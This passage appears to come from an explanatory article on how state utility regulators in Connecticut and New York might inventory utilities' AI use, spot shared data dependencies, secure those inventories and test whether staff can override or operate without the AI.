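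In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, asked the state's utility regulator to open a similar inquiry. Keller (2026) reports in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* that they want an "extensive" review of whether AI helps manage electric, gas and water systems. They cited statements by the utilities Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools.

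According to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, the petition requests information on how much human oversight each AI system has and what protocols govern its use. It also covers outside vendors and possible uses in operations, metering and power-plant maintenance. Tong said the utilities were known to use AI, and that the question was where, why and how. Parts of the article describe the proposed review as covering the regulator's own AI, but Tong's quoted remarks are about the utilities.

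The petition's request about human oversight goes beyond what the coverage of New York's order describes. The answers would show, for example, whether a person approves each action or only watches. But the regulator still has to decide whether to open the inquiry and what to ask.

### What a regulator can learn from an inventory

The strongest reason to require reports is that no single utility can see what it has in common with the others. For example, five utilities might buy demand forecasts from five different vendors that all depend on outside weather data.

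| Utility | Peak demand | Vendor | Weather data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 MW | 1 | Feed X |
| B | 4,000 MW | 2 | Feed X |
| C | 3,000 MW | 3 | Feed Y |
| D | 5,000 MW | 4 | Feed X |
| E | 2,000 MW | 5 | Feed Z |

A regulator who asked only for the vendors' names would see five seemingly independent forecasts, none covering more than 30% of demand. The last column shows that 75% of demand depends on feed X. If that feed's temperatures are too high on a winter evening and the three forecasts that use it come out 4% too low, the utilities will together be short by 600 megawatts at peak. Each company would see only its own share of the error. An inventory therefore has to include data sources, underlying models and cloud services, and many utilities would have to get that information from their vendors first.

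Even a detailed inventory goes out of date. A vendor that updates its model every week will have changed it about 26 times between two reports. The regulator could require immediate notice of major changes, such as a new underlying model or a move from giving advice to controlling equipment, and leave smaller ones for the next report.

An inventory also has to stay secure. CISA and its partners list asset inventories among the data that attackers value most. A public list of which utility uses which model would show an attacker where a single compromise could do the most damage. The commission could publish totals, such as the number of systems that control equipment, and keep the details confidential. Consumers would then have to trust the commission to notice shared weaknesses and act on them. That is a drawback, because Tong complained that the extent of AI use isn't public.

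Some of the relevant AI doesn't belong to utilities. Battery companies, data centres and power traders can affect the grid with their software. A separate operator, NYISO, runs New York's high-voltage grid and answers mainly to the federal regulator, FERC. A local utility's report might not cover the AI that any of these organisations use.

### Why an inventory doesn't test an override

A utility can truthfully report that its staff are allowed to override its AI at any time, even if an attempt would fail. A written report is weaker evidence than a test for each of the six conditions for an override.

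| Condition | What a utility can report | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| A noticed fault | Which monitors check the AI | Insert a faulty recommendation and see whether anyone catches it |
| Authority | Who may switch the AI off | Ask the night shift, without warning, whose permission they need |
| Time | How long an override should take | Time one from the first sign of trouble |
| A working path | The route that commands take | Send a command with the AI's network disconnected |
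| Skill | Hours of training | Give staff a difficult problem to solve without the AI |
| A fallback | What would replace the AI | Run on it during high demand |

The commission wouldn't have to carry out these tests itself. It could require utilities to state in their reports when they last ran without each important AI, for how long, at what level of demand, and what went wrong. It would also be useful to learn that a utility had never done so. Two reports a year would give utilities a regular deadline for testing.

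A utility that reports its own results can run its test on a mild Sunday in April, when demand is low, and report a success. Asking utilities to report the level of demand during the test would expose this. The regulator could also choose some of the dates, as long as the system operator could postpone a test when the grid was already under strain.

### The utilities' side

National Grid told WXXI News that it was reviewing the commission's request and would provide the inventory, and that it already has policies and controls to protect customer data and comply with the law. It may well have them, but protecting customer data does not ensure that a utility can operate without an AI.

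Utilities can argue that they are cautious enough without new rules. National Grid Partners found that 84% of the organisations surveyed take more than a year to get from a pilot to full rollout, up from 66% in 2024 and 78% in 2025. The reasons respondents gave included a shortage of workers with AI skills and the industry's traditionally cautious culture. Most innovation spending (59%) goes to incremental improvements. Utilities are also under pressure to use new tools, since 74% of respondents said that the growth of AI data centres was affecting grid reliability. A regulator that made AI harder to adopt could leave utilities using older methods as grid reliability becomes harder to maintain.

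In the same survey, 87% of respondents said that existing regulatory and rate-case frameworks limited their returns on innovation. (A rate case is the procedure in which a regulator decides what a utility may charge.) This complaint is mainly about money and doesn't show that reporting on AI would slow anyone down. Rollouts were also already taking longer before New York issued its order. The same frameworks could discourage safety spending, because a utility that can't recover the cost of a fallback through its charges has a reason not to maintain one. A regulator that wants utilities to test regularly whether they can operate without AI may therefore have to let them charge for the tests.

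Such tests are easy to run during the long pilots, because the old method is usually still running and the staff still know how to use it. A utility could record how well staff manage without the AI during the pilot, then repeat the test every year after the full rollout. If the results got worse, both the utility and the commission would have evidence of growing dependence before a failure exposed it.
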